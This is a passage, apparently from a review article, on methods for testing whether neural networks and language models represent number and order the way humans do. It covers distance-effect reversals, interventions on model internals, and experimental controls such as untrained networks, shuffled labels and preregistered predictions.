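In 2023, the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued that a network's match with human behaviour or brain activity doesn't show that it works like a brain, because different mechanisms can produce the same match. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a related problem with vision networks. Networks that predict brain responses well may rely on different features from people, such as texture instead of shape, and they fail to reproduce many findings from psychology experiments. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to run controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses.

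Effects that networks share with humans are useful evidence when there are many of them, the predictions are numerical, and researchers test them against rival explanations. Three independent results, each twice as likely with a magnitude code as without one, would together favour a magnitude code by eight to one. A formula with a single Weber fraction is a much stricter test than a general trend, because the same value has to fit every pair of numbers.

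Research on ordered lists shows how behaviour can help distinguish between mechanisms. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that learned different solutions, which led to different predictions about behaviour and neural activity. In a large experiment, people's behaviour was inconsistent with one class of networks, whose solution had seemed intuitive. Von Hecker and Klauer looked for an effect more specific than the distance effect. They argue that if people arrange an order in mental space, they should respond better when an item's position on the screen matches its place in that arrangement.

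#### Reversing the distance effect

The most thorough example is *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of judging an ordered pair. A learner can compare ranks it has already learned, which should make distant pairs easier. Or it can reason through the relations one step at a time, which should make distant pairs harder because they need more steps. If each step is right 95% of the time, for example, a chain of two steps is right 90% of the time and a chain of six only 74%.

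Forty people learned an order of seven items. When they later compared these items without being shown the relations, accuracy rose with the distance between the items in the order. When they compared new items with the relations on the screen, accuracy fell and response times rose with distance. Accuracy showed the same reversal in 15 of 18 language models, which were tested on familiar orders, such as countries ranked by population, and on new orders made up of invented facts about people's heights.

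The researchers then intervened on Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that encoded the familiar order reduced accuracy on familiar items, but not accuracy after step-by-step reasoning. Switching off 32 attention heads that read the relations in the prompt reduced accuracy after reasoning but had little effect on familiar items. These results are much stronger evidence for two mechanisms than either distance effect alone, because each intervention damaged mainly one of them.

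Some results are less decisive. Russin and colleagues also found the reversal in small transformers, but they had trained these models to reason step by step. The classic distance effect in number comparison is mainly an effect on response times, yet people's response times for familiar items did not depend significantly on distance. The small transformers are better evidence about the effects of training. When a few orders dominated the training data, the networks became better at familiar orders and worse at new ones. At intermediate levels of dominance, they did well at both.

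### Denying a magnitude code too quickly

A network can have a magnitude code even if its answers are perfect or its errors differ from ours. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared every pair of two-digit numbers correctly, yet swapping its graded magnitudes changed its answers.

A reversed distance effect can mislead in the same way. Someone who tested a language model only on new orders might conclude that it has no internal ranks. But Russin and colleagues found that the same model can use learned ranks for familiar items and step-by-step reasoning for new ones.

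A network can also have information about number and still score very low. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* reports that a network trained on objects identified the number of dots with 13.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. Its accuracy rose to 77.0% after one pass through a set of number images, and eventually to 99.6%. The first score doesn't show that the network lacked such information, because it had not yet learned to connect its internal states with number labels. A readout trained on its states from before the number training would be a fairer test.

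A network that represents two quantities well might still make strange errors because it parses the question incorrectly, is biased toward the second answer or fails to convert the units. Small changes of wording can also affect the results. Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 to compare two number words, one of them in capitals. When they asked which was "less" or "greater", its confidence was higher if the smaller number was in capitals (.88 against .82). When they asked which was "smaller" or "larger", it was higher if the larger number was in capitals (.83 against .79). Only the second result resembles the human effect, and it would be rash to infer from either whether GPT-3 has a number line.

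### Controls for a careful study

The untrained network should have the same design, inputs and measures as the trained one. To make one, Zhang and Wu drew new random weights, while Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement, so using both methods could show whether the distribution or the arrangement matters. Several random networks are better than one, since a single network may be unusual.

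Researchers can test how much the readout contributes by shuffling the labels. Nasr and colleagues' 81% score came from an additional network that learned to match numbers. If researchers trained the same kind of network on images with random number labels, it should score about 50% on new images with the correct labels. A higher score would suggest that something other than learned number information was helping it. Researchers can also teach a scrambled order, in which 7 might rank below 2, and check whether the distance effect follows the numbers' values or the trained order.

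Russin and colleagues did something similar with 99 people and nine animals. One group read statements matching the animals' real order by weight, and the other read statements matching a shuffled order. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second, so the animals did not determine the direction of the effect.

Testing a network on other ordered lists, such as letters, invented names or familiar objects, shows whether an effect is specific to quantity. These items should match the numbers in frequency, length and how often each is the correct answer. If the effect is the same for numbers and the other items, the network may have learned ranks in general. If it appears only for numbers, a code for quantity becomes more likely, provided that the network knows the other orders equally well.

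Researchers can test whether number frequency causes an effect by changing how often each number appears in the training data. If a size effect disappears when all numbers are equally common, it probably comes from frequency, as in the model by Verguts, Fias and Stevens. Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model, but they can train smaller ones on text with different number frequencies and run the same tests on each.

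Finally, researchers should write down their predictions before they see the results. Wang and Varma tested three effects on six sets of images at 90 stages of training, which gives 1,620 values, and some could look human-like by chance. They reduced this risk by using measures from earlier studies, but they still had to choose how many passes through the photographs equal a year of childhood. A good plan would specify the pairs, the layer, the measure, the expected size of the effect, and the result expected under a rival explanation for the same pairs.
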